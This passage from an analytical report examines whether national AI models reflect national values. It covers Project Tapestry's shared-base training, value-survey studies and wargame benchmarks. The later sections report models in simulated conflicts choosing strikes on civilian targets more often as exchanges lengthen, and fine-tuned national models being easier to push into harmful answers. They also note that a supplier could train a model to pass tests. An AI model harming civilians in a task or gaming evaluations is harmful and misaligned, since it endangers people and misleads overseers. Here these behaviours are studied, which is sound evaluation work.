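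Schmitt considers the legal differences "more manageable than it may seem at first glance". NATO has decades of experience with them, its members' legal advisers meet regularly, and the United States accepts much of Protocol I as customary law. The ten-target example partly supports him, since the two countries classified six targets in the same way and proportionality removed the dispute about the dam. Allies also sometimes take part in operations that seem to depend on the American reading. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coalition Targeting ISIS's Oil* reports that both US and coalition aircraft took part in the campaign against Islamic State's oil. Some of those allies may have had a narrower justification, such as that the oil supplied fuel for the group's fighters.

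But Schmitt was describing a system in which officers and lawyers notice a conflict and work around it. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, warns that allies who build decision aids on different legal and doctrinal assumptions may field systems their partners cannot use. Hill worries that members might feel that fast AI-supported decisions bypass NATO's political control and its practice of deciding by consensus, and then turn against the technology altogether.

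American and European views on AI in targeting have since diverged, according to Kliman's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026). The United States already uses AI to help select targets and has distanced itself from an international blueprint for responsible military AI that 60 countries endorsed in 2024. European allies have generally been more cautious. Kliman fears that if each side writes its own view into binding standards, the two defence industries will split into separate markets.

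He recommends that the allies begin with uses further from combat, such as logistics, cyber defence and processing surveillance data. Logistics and cyber defence are sensible places to start, but processing surveillance data is riskier than it looks. Lynch's contradictory reports would come from that kind of work, and a label on a satellite picture can determine whether a pipeline is a lawful target.

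The allies could use existing agreements to test one another's models. In 2021 Stanley-Lockman listed 11 countries that had agreements with the Pentagon allowing each side to use the other's military test sites for a fee. Eight of the 11 were then in NATO, and two more, Finland and Sweden, have joined since.

Under these agreements, an ally could test an American model at its own site on a set of cases like the ten targets and have its own lawyers judge the answers. The partners would have to restrict access to the results, because an enemy could use a list of the targets that each ally refuses to attack to decide where to put its headquarters.

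## Project Tapestry, a shared base model with national versions

In Lynch's NATO scenario, two countries train separate models and discover the differences only when the reports conflict. Under Project Tapestry, countries would train one base model together, then each adapt its own copy. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, mostly research bodies and companies, launched the project in April 2026 and wants governments to join. Its first trials, which were small, ended on 1 September. The consortium has yet to write most of its rules.

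### Who is taking part, and why

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) lists partners including India's publicly funded AI developer BharatGen, Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in New York, and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. Common Crawl, which collects web pages for AI training, joined for the stage that began in September, as did the privacy organisation OpenMined and the mobile operators' association GSMA. No government is on the list, but some have links to the project. India's principal scientific adviser endorsed it in June, when the AI Alliance also announced that Vietnam's National Innovation Center was involved.

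Yann LeCun, the project's chief science adviser, argues that open weights give most countries a finished model to download but no influence over how it was made. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's founding director, makes a similar point in an article in the Indian magazine Shaastra about dependence on American models after the Fable 5 shutdown. He says India must control the data, the architecture, the training and "the values embedded in post-training".

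There is also a commercial argument for the project. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), which describes a planning meeting in Paris in May, people will not use a national model that is much weaker than the leading ones, and most countries cannot build a leading one alone. Those countries would therefore have to pool their data, computers and staff.

### The training loop

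The design has five steps:

1. The consortium chooses a base model. It will start with an existing open-weight model and plans to train a small one from scratch by the end of 2026.
2. Each partner receives the base and continues pretraining it on its own data and its own computers.
3. The partner subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended up with. It sends this difference, called a weight delta, to a central coordinator, and the data stays at home.
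4. Reviewers examine the deltas. The coordinator merges the accepted ones into a new base and sends it to every partner, and the cycle starts again.
5. Each partner makes a national version by post-training its own copy. It owns this version and does not have to send any of it back.

The loop resembles the federated learning that Thales proposes and that phone makers use for features such as keyboard prediction. According to a Project Tapestry reference document (2026), its own "consortium training" would connect a few dozen large institutions instead of millions of phones with a little data each. Each institution would train the whole model for hundreds or thousands of steps before reporting back. Because the partners would exchange results so much less often than computers in an ordinary data centre, which do so at every step or every few steps, they could use the public internet instead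 of very fast connections.

A partner can choose how much to share. It can publish a dataset, let the consortium train on the data without redistributing it, keep the data at home and return only weight deltas, or use the data solely in its national version.

### How the coordinator merges two partners' changes

In its simplest form, merging is a weighted average:

W′ = W + a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + aₙΔₙ

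W is the old base, W′ is the new one, and Δ₁ to Δₙ are the partners' weight deltas. The shares a₁ to aₙ add up to 1 and determine how much each partner counts. Classic federated learning sets each share by the amount of data the partner trained on. Tapestry plans to build on a newer method, DiLoCo, which also accounts for the direction of earlier changes, but the shares matter in the same way.

Suppose a single weight starts at 0.50. Partner A trains on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and ends at 0.70, a change of +0.20. Partner B trains on 100 billion and ends at 0.40, a change of −0.10.

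| Merging rule | A's share | B's share | New value of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to data | 75% | 25% | 0.625 |
| In proportion to data, with a cap of 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Reviewers reject B's update | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |

No single weight in a real model stands for a moral opinion. But if a higher number here made the model more likely to advise young adults to follow their parents' wishes, a country that joined later would receive a model whose advice depended on which row of the table the consortium had chosen. That third country would have had no part in the choice, and each of the two partners would only have trained on its own data.

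Disagreement can also preserve the views of someone outside the consortium. If B's change had been −0.20 and the shares equal, the two changes would have cancelled out, leaving the weight at 0.50, the value set by the company that built the original open-weight model.

### Do a partner's values stay out of the shared base?

In its invitation to the Paris workshop, the AI Alliance promised that partners could apply their own values to their national versions and that "those choices never leak into the shared global base". This is true of step 5 if partners follow the design. For example, if a partner post-trains a copy to follow its speech law and never returns that copy or anything made with it, the law has no route into the base.

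Step 2 is different because a partner's pretraining data also contains values. If a partner trained on its national press, the weight delta it returned would contain any slant the model had learned, even if nobody intended to export it. Llama 2 learned such a slant from state-scripted Chinese news.

The AI Alliance expects this kind of training to change values. Its technical website lists "culturally grounded continued pretraining" as one way to make a national version reflect local values. If the method works there, it will also change the model's values in step 2, and the delta will include that change. A partner could avoid this by returning only what the model learned from, say, chemistry papers and tax tables, but then the partner's culture would have little influence on the base.

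The consortium also invites direct contributions that contain judgements. Its list of useful data includes "preference & feedback data", records of which answers people preferred. If the coordinator trained the base model on one country's ratings, it would push every partner's model towards the answers that country's raters liked.

Reviewers also have influence. Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* describes a small prototype that rejects updates below a quality floor and can cap any one partner's share. Both precautions are sensible, but someone has to choose the test used to measure quality. If it consisted mainly of English exam questions, a useful update from a partner whose data is in Vietnamese could fail. Reviewers would also have to judge each update without seeing the data behind it, because the data stays with the partner. They could question the updated model,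 but they would miss a slant on any subject they didn't ask about.

Some influence of this kind is arguably the project's purpose. LeCun complains that most countries have no say in how base models are made, and a base model that absorbed nothing from its partners would not change that. The consortium can promise that partners' post-training will stay private, but it cannot give partners a role in shaping the base model while keeping their values out of it.

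Project Tapestry could instead measure the effect of each merge by putting the same questions to the base model before and after, in each partner's language. If it published the answers, partners could see how the base had changed before they adopted it. A contributor to the project has written code for a related test, which averages models trained on different cultures over several rounds and tracks whether they stay distinct or converge. By June the contributor had run it only on a toy model.

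### The first trials in India, Australia and the United States

The AI Alliance calls Project Tapestry's first stage Milestone Zero. In two trials, four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. The sites were BharatGen in India, Monash in Australia, and two others in Sydney and Virginia. Each trial probably connected two sites, since the next stage is meant to move from two sites to many.

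When the sites merged their models half as many times, with the total amount of training held constant, the result was about a third worse. The project's summary does not say what measure this figure is based on, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Merging less often probably hurts because copies trained on different data drift apart, and the longer they drift, the less well their average works.

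This complicates the design, which favours infrequent merging because partners remain independent for longer, slow connections are enough, and a delta that sums up thousands of training steps reveals less about any one document than a delta from a single step. If good performance requires more frequent merging, partners will have to give up some of these advantages.

Unequal computing power was another problem. The Indian site had more processors and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. The Indian copy therefore learned little from Australia's data. In a larger consortium, such differences in speed could give the best-equipped partners more influence even if the official shares were equal. Waiting for the slowest site would prevent this but leave expensive computers idle.

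The system handled lost connections well. When one site dropped out, the other continued training with the latest update it had, and no site waited for another beyond a set limit. A cable fault or political dispute could therefore cut a partner off for a while without stopping its own work.

These trials tested the exchange of weights more than the politics of merging them, because the two research teams were friendly and had little reason to reject each other's updates or argue about shares.

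### Different survey answers, similar behaviour

The AI Alliance reports, under the heading "What didn't work", that continued pretraining on culturally grounded text changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

The finding probably comes from an experiment that the contributor jneums (2026) posted in June as *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*. The experiment trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese open-weight model, on each of two sets of Arabic Wikipedia articles of similar length. One set covered subjects such as religion, family and law, and the other subjects such as weather, sport and mathematics. This made it possible to separate the effect of Egyptian or Arab values from the effect of training on more Arabic text.

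The models then answered ten questions in Arabic based on the World Values Survey, such as how important God is and whether most people can be trusted. Their answers placed them on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival and security to an emphasis on self-expression. The target was Egypt's position on the map. In a separate test of behaviour, the models wrote freely about what they would do in concrete situations, and another program matched each reply to a set of prepared options.

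In the final run, jneums repeated the training with four different samples of the articles. The copy trained on value-laden text moved 0.051 further towards Egypt than the copy trained on neutral text, on axes that run from −1 to 1. The difference was about three times as large as its typical variation between samples, so it was probably real. But the experiment failed the test jneums had set in advance, because the value-laden copy moved only 0.039 towards Egypt from the original model, short of the required 0.05. In the version of Qwen already post-trained as an assistant, the difference between the two copies disappeared.

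An earlier run had seemed far more convincing because it produced a difference of 0.080, more than seven times the variation between repeats. But the effect disappeared with newly collected articles. The repeats had all used the same articles, so they could not show how much the result depended on the choice of text. A government that commissions a test of its national version should ask for repeats with different training text.

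The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In one run none of the trained copies changed its behaviour, and in a later one the value-laden copy moved 0.067 towards Egypt. The model was small, and even the larger runs used only about 800,000 tokens of value-laden text, far less than a national library could supply. Matching free replies to prepared options is also a crude measure of behaviour. More text or a better test might well reveal an effect that these runs missed.

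Even so, the gap suggests that a survey is not enough to check a national version. In most runs, instructing the original model to answer as an Egyptian moved its survey answers at least as far as the training did. A ministry that relied on a survey could therefore approve a model that had learned little beyond how to answer questions about values. The model might agree that children owe their parents obedience, but still give a student who wants to work abroad against her parents' wishes the same advice as it did before the training.

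If cultural training barely affects behaviour, the updates that partners return to the shared base will have little effect on other countries' models either. Closing the gap is one of the AI Alliance's three aims for Milestone One, planned for September to November 2026. If it succeeds, national versions will follow local values more closely, and partners' updates will carry more of those values into the base.

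The other two aims are to connect more sites whose computing power differs widely and to turn draft rules on data into a framework that partners can sign. At the end of November, the project page still listed all three aims as the next things to test and gave no results.

### Who decides on merges, certificates and exit

Each partner writes the rules for its own national version, but authority over the shared base is much less settled. At the Paris workshop, Dean Wampler of IBM, one of the project's lead architects, proposed borrowing from open-source software, where trusted maintainers review each change before it enters the common code. The consortium would record every contribution and be able to undo individual ones. It has not decided who the maintainers would be or how a partner could appeal a rejection.

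Eight provisional work groups are supposed to fill in the details. The charter of one, Project Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group*, includes the questions of who decides how often partners contribute and how to weight contributions without letting anyone take over the project. These choices produced the four different numbers in the example above. The project also has not decided which safety rules belong in the shared base and which each partner may set. It has no list equivalent to OpenAI's red lines, which apply to every government that uses OpenAI's models.

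According to Project Tapestry's *Work Groups*, another group will define tests, certification criteria and release conditions for models. Its work is supposed to cover claims about cultural alignment as well as safety and capability. The September finding would make it hard to justify a certificate based on survey answers alone.

GovTech Singapore's guide to federated learning, *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, advises organisers to record how they select participants, how they weight them and what they do when one drops out, so that others can repeat the process. As a modest first step, Tapestry could publish such a record for every merge, which would let partners check the arithmetic even before they had agreed on all the rules.

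The technical website promises partners a "right to exit". A partner that leaves should keep its data and its copy of the model, but it is unclear what happens to its past contributions. Suppose B leaves after the merge with equal shares, which set the weight at 0.55. Undoing B's part of the change, −0.05, gives 0.60, but if B had never joined, A's update would have counted in full and the weight would be 0.70. The problem gets worse after another round, because A has by then trained on a base that B helped shape, so subtracting B's old update no longer removes all of B's influence.

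Hector Liu of MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, told the Paris workshop that developers need to be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, in case a government later wants to audit a collection of texts or remove its influence. A consortium whose partners store their data locally can trace behaviour this way only if every partner keeps good records and lets someone inspect them.

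### How much the architecture can protect

The AI Alliance says that Tapestry's protections will be "enforceable at the protocol level, not dependent on policy or goodwill". Christopher Nguyễn, Tapestry's chief architect and the head of Aitomatic, calls the principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should join and then lose access because another party changes its business model or strategy.

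The Fable 5 shutdown and Meta's decision to keep its best models closed support his argument. A Tapestry partner would have its own copy of the weights. It would also never hand over its raw data, so it would not need to rely on anyone's promise to delete that data.

But a partner excluded from the next merge would be left with an ageing model, like an ally still using an old version of Llama. The coordinator that produces each new base model is also a central point of control. The AI Alliance is an American non-profit, and several of the project's leaders work for IBM, so a US order could disrupt future merges even if every partner's copy kept running.

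Keeping data at home also does not guarantee that it stays secret. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from the updates that computers exchange at each training step. Tapestry's reference document says only that its deltas, which are exchanged less often, carry a lower risk, and no formal privacy guarantee is claimed for the prototype. In the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, Wampler lists preventing the shared model from memorising private data among the hard problems. A hospital or an army would need tests for such leaks before it returned any updates.

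Wampler also told the Paris workshop that technical safeguards would not be enough without matching rules for running the consortium. This is more realistic than the claim that goodwill is unnecessary. Software can enforce a 60 per cent cap on one partner's share, but people must set the cap, decide whether two laboratories funded by the same state count as one partner, and agree on when to change the rule.

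It is also uncertain whether Tapestry will reach the scale of the leading models. The AI Alliance plans no leading-edge training run before summer 2027, and will go ahead only if it has enough computing power, data and money by then. A government can already download a large open-weight model such as Muse Spark Open and post-train it on its own, provided the licence allows the intended use. That is the simpler choice for a country whose language and institutions such models already handle well. Tapestry has more to offer a country whose most important texts are not on the open web, because post-training alone is a poor way to teach a model a language or legal system that was barely present in its original training data.

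## Experiments on whether national models hold national values

Project Tapestry's first trials changed a model's answers to a values survey more than its behaviour. Other researchers have tested finished models, including several that governments or national companies promote as reflecting their country. Their results suggest that a model's country of origin poorly predicts its values, and that the way researchers test a model strongly affects what they find.

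### Chinese models with American survey answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models made in China, where the rules require "socialist core values", answer moral questions as Chinese people do. They gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and ten American ones, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

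Respondents to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire rate how well each of 36 statements about care, equality, reward for merit, loyalty, authority and purity describes them. The team had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people for comparison. It also took 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people had answered. Academic psychologists and survey researchers wrote the questions, so neither government chose the values tested.

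The team compared patterns of answers, ignoring each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings. In an invented example, a model rates how justifiable divorce, homosexuality and corporal punishment are, and gives them 8, 8 and 2 out of 10. An American respondent gives 7, 6 and 2, and a Chinese respondent gives 3, 2 and 4. Subtracting each respondent's own average leaves (2, 2, −4) for the model, (2, 1, −3) for the American and (0, −1, 1) for the Chinese respondent. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two of these lists, where 1 means the same pattern and −1 means the opposite pattern. The model scores 0.98 with the American and −0.87 with the Chinese respondent.

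On both questionnaires, the models' answers were more like Americans' than Chinese people's, although a few models were left out of the World Values Survey comparison because they refused some questions. On that survey, the models' average similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, made its answers only slightly more like Chinese people's.

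Much of the difference came from a few subjects. The models and the American respondents gave high ratings to statements about caring for others, while the Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. The models also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

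Most developers keep their training data secret, so Haslett and colleagues can only suggest causes. About half the text on the web is in English. Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, which could pass on values in the way that Liu and colleagues demonstrated. Finally, developers everywhere use fine-tuning methods designed in the United States to make models harmless, and avoiding harm is closely related to care.

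These results leave open whether China's rules have failed, because the team had to exclude questions about security and political regimes, for which the survey had no Chinese answers. A Chinese regulator probably cares more about what a model writes on party rule than on casual sex, and a model could satisfy the regulator on party rule while still answering questions about casual sex like an American.

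### Exam questions from six countries

A model's knowledge of a country is easier to test than its values. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (2025), Chae, Kim and colleagues compared ten models on questions about the United States, France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Norway. They counted a model as sovereign if domestic institutions had developed it with local data and presented it as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models.

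For each country, the team assembled between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in the local language, mostly from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams, so state bodies had a large indirect influence on what counted as knowing the country. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Developers built the Thai and Nordic models from Llama 3 8B, a small American model.

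| Country | National model | National model's score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85 | 82 | 46 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95 | 98 | 82 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 72 | 88 | 38 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46 | 73 | 47 |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61 | 95 | 62 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on its own country. The Thai and Nordic models are much smaller than GPT-4o, which makes the comparison unfair, but neither beat the Llama model it was built from either. The Nordic model is also Swedish, so Norway is not quite its home country. Local development seems to have helped in South Korea, where HyperClovaX scored at least 14 percentage points higher than the large French and Chinese models.

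Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. For answers to questions about Korean customs, they gave GPT-4o 4.8 for cultural fit and HyperClovaX 4.3. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. With so few raters, these differences are only suggestive, but an exam alone would not have shown HyperClovaX's higher score on the novel.

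Safety was a bigger problem, because the Thai and Nordic models were easier to push into harmful answers than the original Llama model. This fits earlier evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Chae and colleagues used only one method of attack, and the models might rank differently under another. Even so, an ally that receives a national version should not assume that the original developer's safety results still apply.

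### Stable rankings and shifting scores

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tests the choices a model makes, since a model can know a custom without following it. It uses 224 short scenarios that each offer two defensible options. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall at the secular end of a scale from sacred to secular values, or at the freer end of a scale from obedience to personal freedom.

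The scales come from research based on the World Values Survey. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios that define how each value looks in practice, and three experts reviewed them.

The scenarios cover seven themes, such as family and work, and put the model in one of four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf, or judging another person's behaviour. Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times, and 11 of them also answered a Russian translation. The team could therefore check whether the models' relative positions stayed the same when the role, theme or language changed.

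On average, 80 per cent of the models' choices fell at the secular or freer end when they judged other people, but only 57 per cent did when they acted as agents. A ministry that required at least 60 per cent would pass the average model as a judge and fail it as an agent, with no change to its training.

The models' ranking varied less between roles than their scores did. The team measured agreement between the four roles' rankings with a coefficient that equals 1 if they are identical and averages 0.25 if they are random. It was 0.74 for the scale of obedience and freedom and 0.51 for the scale of sacred and secular values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but T-Lite, a small Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the first scale. A large difference between two models is therefore informative even when their exact scores are not, but small differences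 in the middle of the ranking mean little.

Switching to Russian changed scores by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average, and models from Russian companies did not consistently shift more than the others. However, Didenko and colleagues varied the situation and language but used a single prompt template, so they did not test whether paraphrasing the instructions would change the results.

The order of the options is another weakness. The secular or freer choice came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the team could identify it automatically, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal than it is. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the team did not keep the details of that pilot. Because no people took the test, it can show that one model is more secular than another, but not which model is closer to the values of Russians or anyone else.

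### A Sri Lankan value set chosen by survey

Sri Lanka has no official list of national values. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tried to compile a list by asking Sri Lankans. They collected 51 candidate values from international questionnaires and from seven chatbots, which they asked for values associated with Sri Lankan society. They then surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English and kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed. The volunteers therefore determined the final list, but from candidates that researchers and chatbots had chosen.

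The wording of the questions affected the result. Accountability won 92 per cent support and anti-corruption only 8 per cent, although the two ideas overlap. Many respondents called political freedom unimportant when asked directly but supported it when the survey described a situation, and the team suspects that the term was unfamiliar. The final list also did not strictly follow the vote. Peace got only 32 per cent, but one of the published sample questions is based on it.

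To turn the list into training data, the team used GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to match 46,717 Sri Lankan news items to values. The model then wrote about 150,000 short examples, each with a situation, a value and an explanation of how the situation supports the value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala version. Every example supports a value, so the data doesn't cover what a model should do when two values conflict.

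The team fine-tuned three open-weight models on 120,000 of these examples and 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala. It tested them on 1,000 questions about which of two statements is justifiable, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers. Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, improved from 61 to 86 per cent overall and from 49 to 80 per cent in Sinhala. Similar training lowered the score of Aya Expanse 8B, made by the Canadian company Cohere, from 73 to 57 per cent. The team thinks Aya may need different training settings.

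It is unclear how much of Qwen's improvement came from better knowledge of values. Before the training, 18 per cent of its answers were in an unusable format, and afterwards none were. The team did not report results for a copy trained only on the general Sinhala instructions, which would have separated the effect of better Sinhala. The Egyptian pilot for Project Tapestry was much smaller but did include such a comparison.

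Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95 per cent without any of this training. One reason may be that many of the questions have answers that people almost anywhere would accept. In the sample question on peace, a colleague is spreading false rumours, and the model must choose between spreading a rumour in return and talking to the colleague calmly in private. Muthugala and colleagues say they test whether models can apply widely shared values in Sri Lankan settings. Such a test is useful for a chatbot that serves Sri Lankans but reveals little about subjects on which Sri Lankans and their partners disagree.

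### Strikes in simulated conflicts

Defence ministries need to know how a model behaves when it recommends the use of force. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, copies of one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall set the conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East and kept everything else the same.

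He sorted the possible targets into military ones, civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and "dual-use" ones such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
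| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Even Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time, but a simulation could include up to 252 actions, and two-thirds of its simulations included at least one such choice. A tester who asked it a few dozen separate questions could easily have seen none.

As longer exchanges went on, the models also chose strikes expected to kill more civilians. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks of the same kind. The average for the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made no clear difference to strikes on civilian targets, but Gemini attacked dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

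Drinkall concludes that an armed force that chooses a model also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept. The comparison between models supports this, since all three faced the same situations, although not every difference was statistically significant. The absolute figures are less reliable because half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and because no human officers played the same game.

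He also had to fix the status of each target in advance, so a commercial airport always counted as civilian, regardless of how the enemy was using it. He tested general models, so the results do not show whether the training behind Defense Llama made such strikes more or less likely.

### Advice that changes with the country

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with Scale AI to test foreign-policy advice from AI models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios, split equally among escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students working for Scale wrote and reviewed the scenarios. The first drafts referred only to "Actor A" and "Actor B". The team then replaced these labels with the names of real countries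 in many combinations, which produced 66,473 questions.

This design can separate the effect of a country's name from the effect of the facts. If a model's advice is to blockade a rival's port when the country is Britain, but to negotiate when it is Russia in an otherwise identical situation, the name must have caused the difference.

All seven models in the first version showed some bias of this kind. They often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Overall, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

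A later version of Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The Chinese and American models thus shared this bias.

The cause is uncertain. Models may have learned from histories and news reports in which Western powers often intervene abroad, or their answers may reflect an assumption that some countries have stronger armed forces. Some difference could be reasonable, since the same blockade is riskier for a weak navy. But a British official unaware of the bias could mistake a model's answer for a neutral assessment of the crisis.

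Jensen and colleagues stress that their scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark can show a model's tendencies but not whether they are wrong. They keep most of the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for slant. They recommend fine-tuning models to suit an institution's objectives, a service that Scale sells.

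CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* calls on the United States and China to discuss common benchmarks for crisis management. Allies could more easily begin by discussing such benchmarks among themselves, because they already share some crisis plans. Each ally would still have to decide for itself what counts as good advice.

### What a values survey can and cannot prove

Researchers like surveys because they are cheap and because thousands of people have already answered the same questions. But a questionnaire written for people may not measure the same thing in a model. Didenko and colleagues describe research by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Many questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties". People who agree with one statement usually disagree with its opposite,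 with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite too, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81.

A high score for loyalty may therefore reflect a tendency to agree. Haslett's team reduced this problem by subtracting each respondent's average rating. This corrects for uniformly high ratings, but it does not show that a model would act on the preferences that remain.

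Other evidence suggests that models' stated values often do not predict their behavior. In one experiment that Didenko and colleagues cite, the correlation between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task was below 0.3. In another, models' questionnaire answers had almost no relation to how they completed descriptions of everyday situations. These results are consistent with the gap that Project Tapestry found.

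Surveys are still useful for spotting changes. If an update changes a model's answers a lot, officials know to look more closely.

### Whose values a national average represents

Even a perfect survey would not settle whose answers should count. In Haslett's data on moral foundations, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Chinese respondents disagreed with one another so much that their average described few of them well.

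Majority votes have a similar problem. Of the 205 people in the Sri Lankan survey, 162 were Sinhalese. If everyone had answered every question, 103 Sinhalese respondents could have passed a value that nobody else supported. In practice, the ethnic groups agreed about most of the popular values, such as family and hospitality, and differed clearly about spirituality. But the survey included only three Burghers, far too few to represent this small community of partly European descent.

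Tamil speakers could take the survey in their own language, but the team produced no training data or test questions in Tamil. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not fully cover Tamil-speaking Sri Lanka. If a government adopted such a model for public services, its Tamil citizens might be using one that nobody had tested in their language.

Averages can also mislead about the models themselves. In earlier research, Didenko's team found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, made strongly individualist choices in some situations and strongly collectivist ones in others. Their average scores looked moderate, even though users would have encountered strong choices in both directions.

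A better report on a national version of a model would give results for each large community and each type of task. Where citizens are deeply divided, the government has to decide whether the model should describe the disagreement or take the majority's side, and it can't settle that question with a survey.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

None of the six studies tested a model as recent as Fable 5. The comparison of exam knowledge is probably the most dated, because general models have improved quickly in less common languages. On the Sri Lankan benchmark, Gemma 3 27B scored 85 per cent, and the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B scored ten points higher. This makes it harder to justify a small national model by its local knowledge alone.

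The American lean in survey answers may last longer. Haslett's sample included successive versions of GPT, Claude and Qwen, and all of them leaned the same way. Reasoning before answering may not change much either. When Didenko's team turned on reasoning in five models, 90 to 97 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same.

The figures on air strikes and escalation are the least safe to apply to other model versions, because developers often change post-training between versions and these tests covered only one or two from each model family. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* describes a dashboard that the researchers update as they test new models. For a buyer, the dashboard is more useful than a single published ranking.

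### What a partner should test before accepting a model

If Norway is considering a military planning assistant that an ally has tuned to its own doctrine, Norwegian officials should test the whole product, including its instructions and filters, on the tasks their officers will use it for. They should also run the same tests on the base model to learn which problems came from the ally's tuning.

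Norwegian lawyers and officers would write the questions and the answer key. About half the questions might cover subjects on which the two countries' rules differ, and the other half would show how often the model makes ordinary mistakes. Norwegian officers should answer the same questions, so the ministry can compare the model with the people it would assist. The ministry would also need to keep the questions secret from the supplier, which could otherwise train the model to pass.

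Testers should ask each question in Norwegian and English, paraphrase it, reverse the order of the options, and have the model both give advice and act as an agent. They should also swap the countries' names. If the model recommended that the United States use force in 30 of 100 situations but that Norway do so in only 18 of the same 100, the officials should find out why before relying on its advice.

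Some of the tests have to be long exercises, since harmful choices may appear only after many turns. The ministry would also need many of them. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model. A model that struck no civilian target in 30 simulations might still have a true rate of almost 10 per cent. At that rate, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of striking none in 30. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, Norway would need about 300 simulations without such a strike.

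Safety tests would have to start over, because the ally's tuning may have weakened the base model's safeguards. A civilian ministry would also need enough testers from each community it serves.

The two governments should agree in advance on what happens when the model fails. If it gets a Norwegian rule wrong, the supplier may be able to fix the problem by giving it the text of the law. If it chooses more harmful targets as an exercise goes on, it probably needs retraining, which Norway would have to be able to do itself or require the supplier to do.
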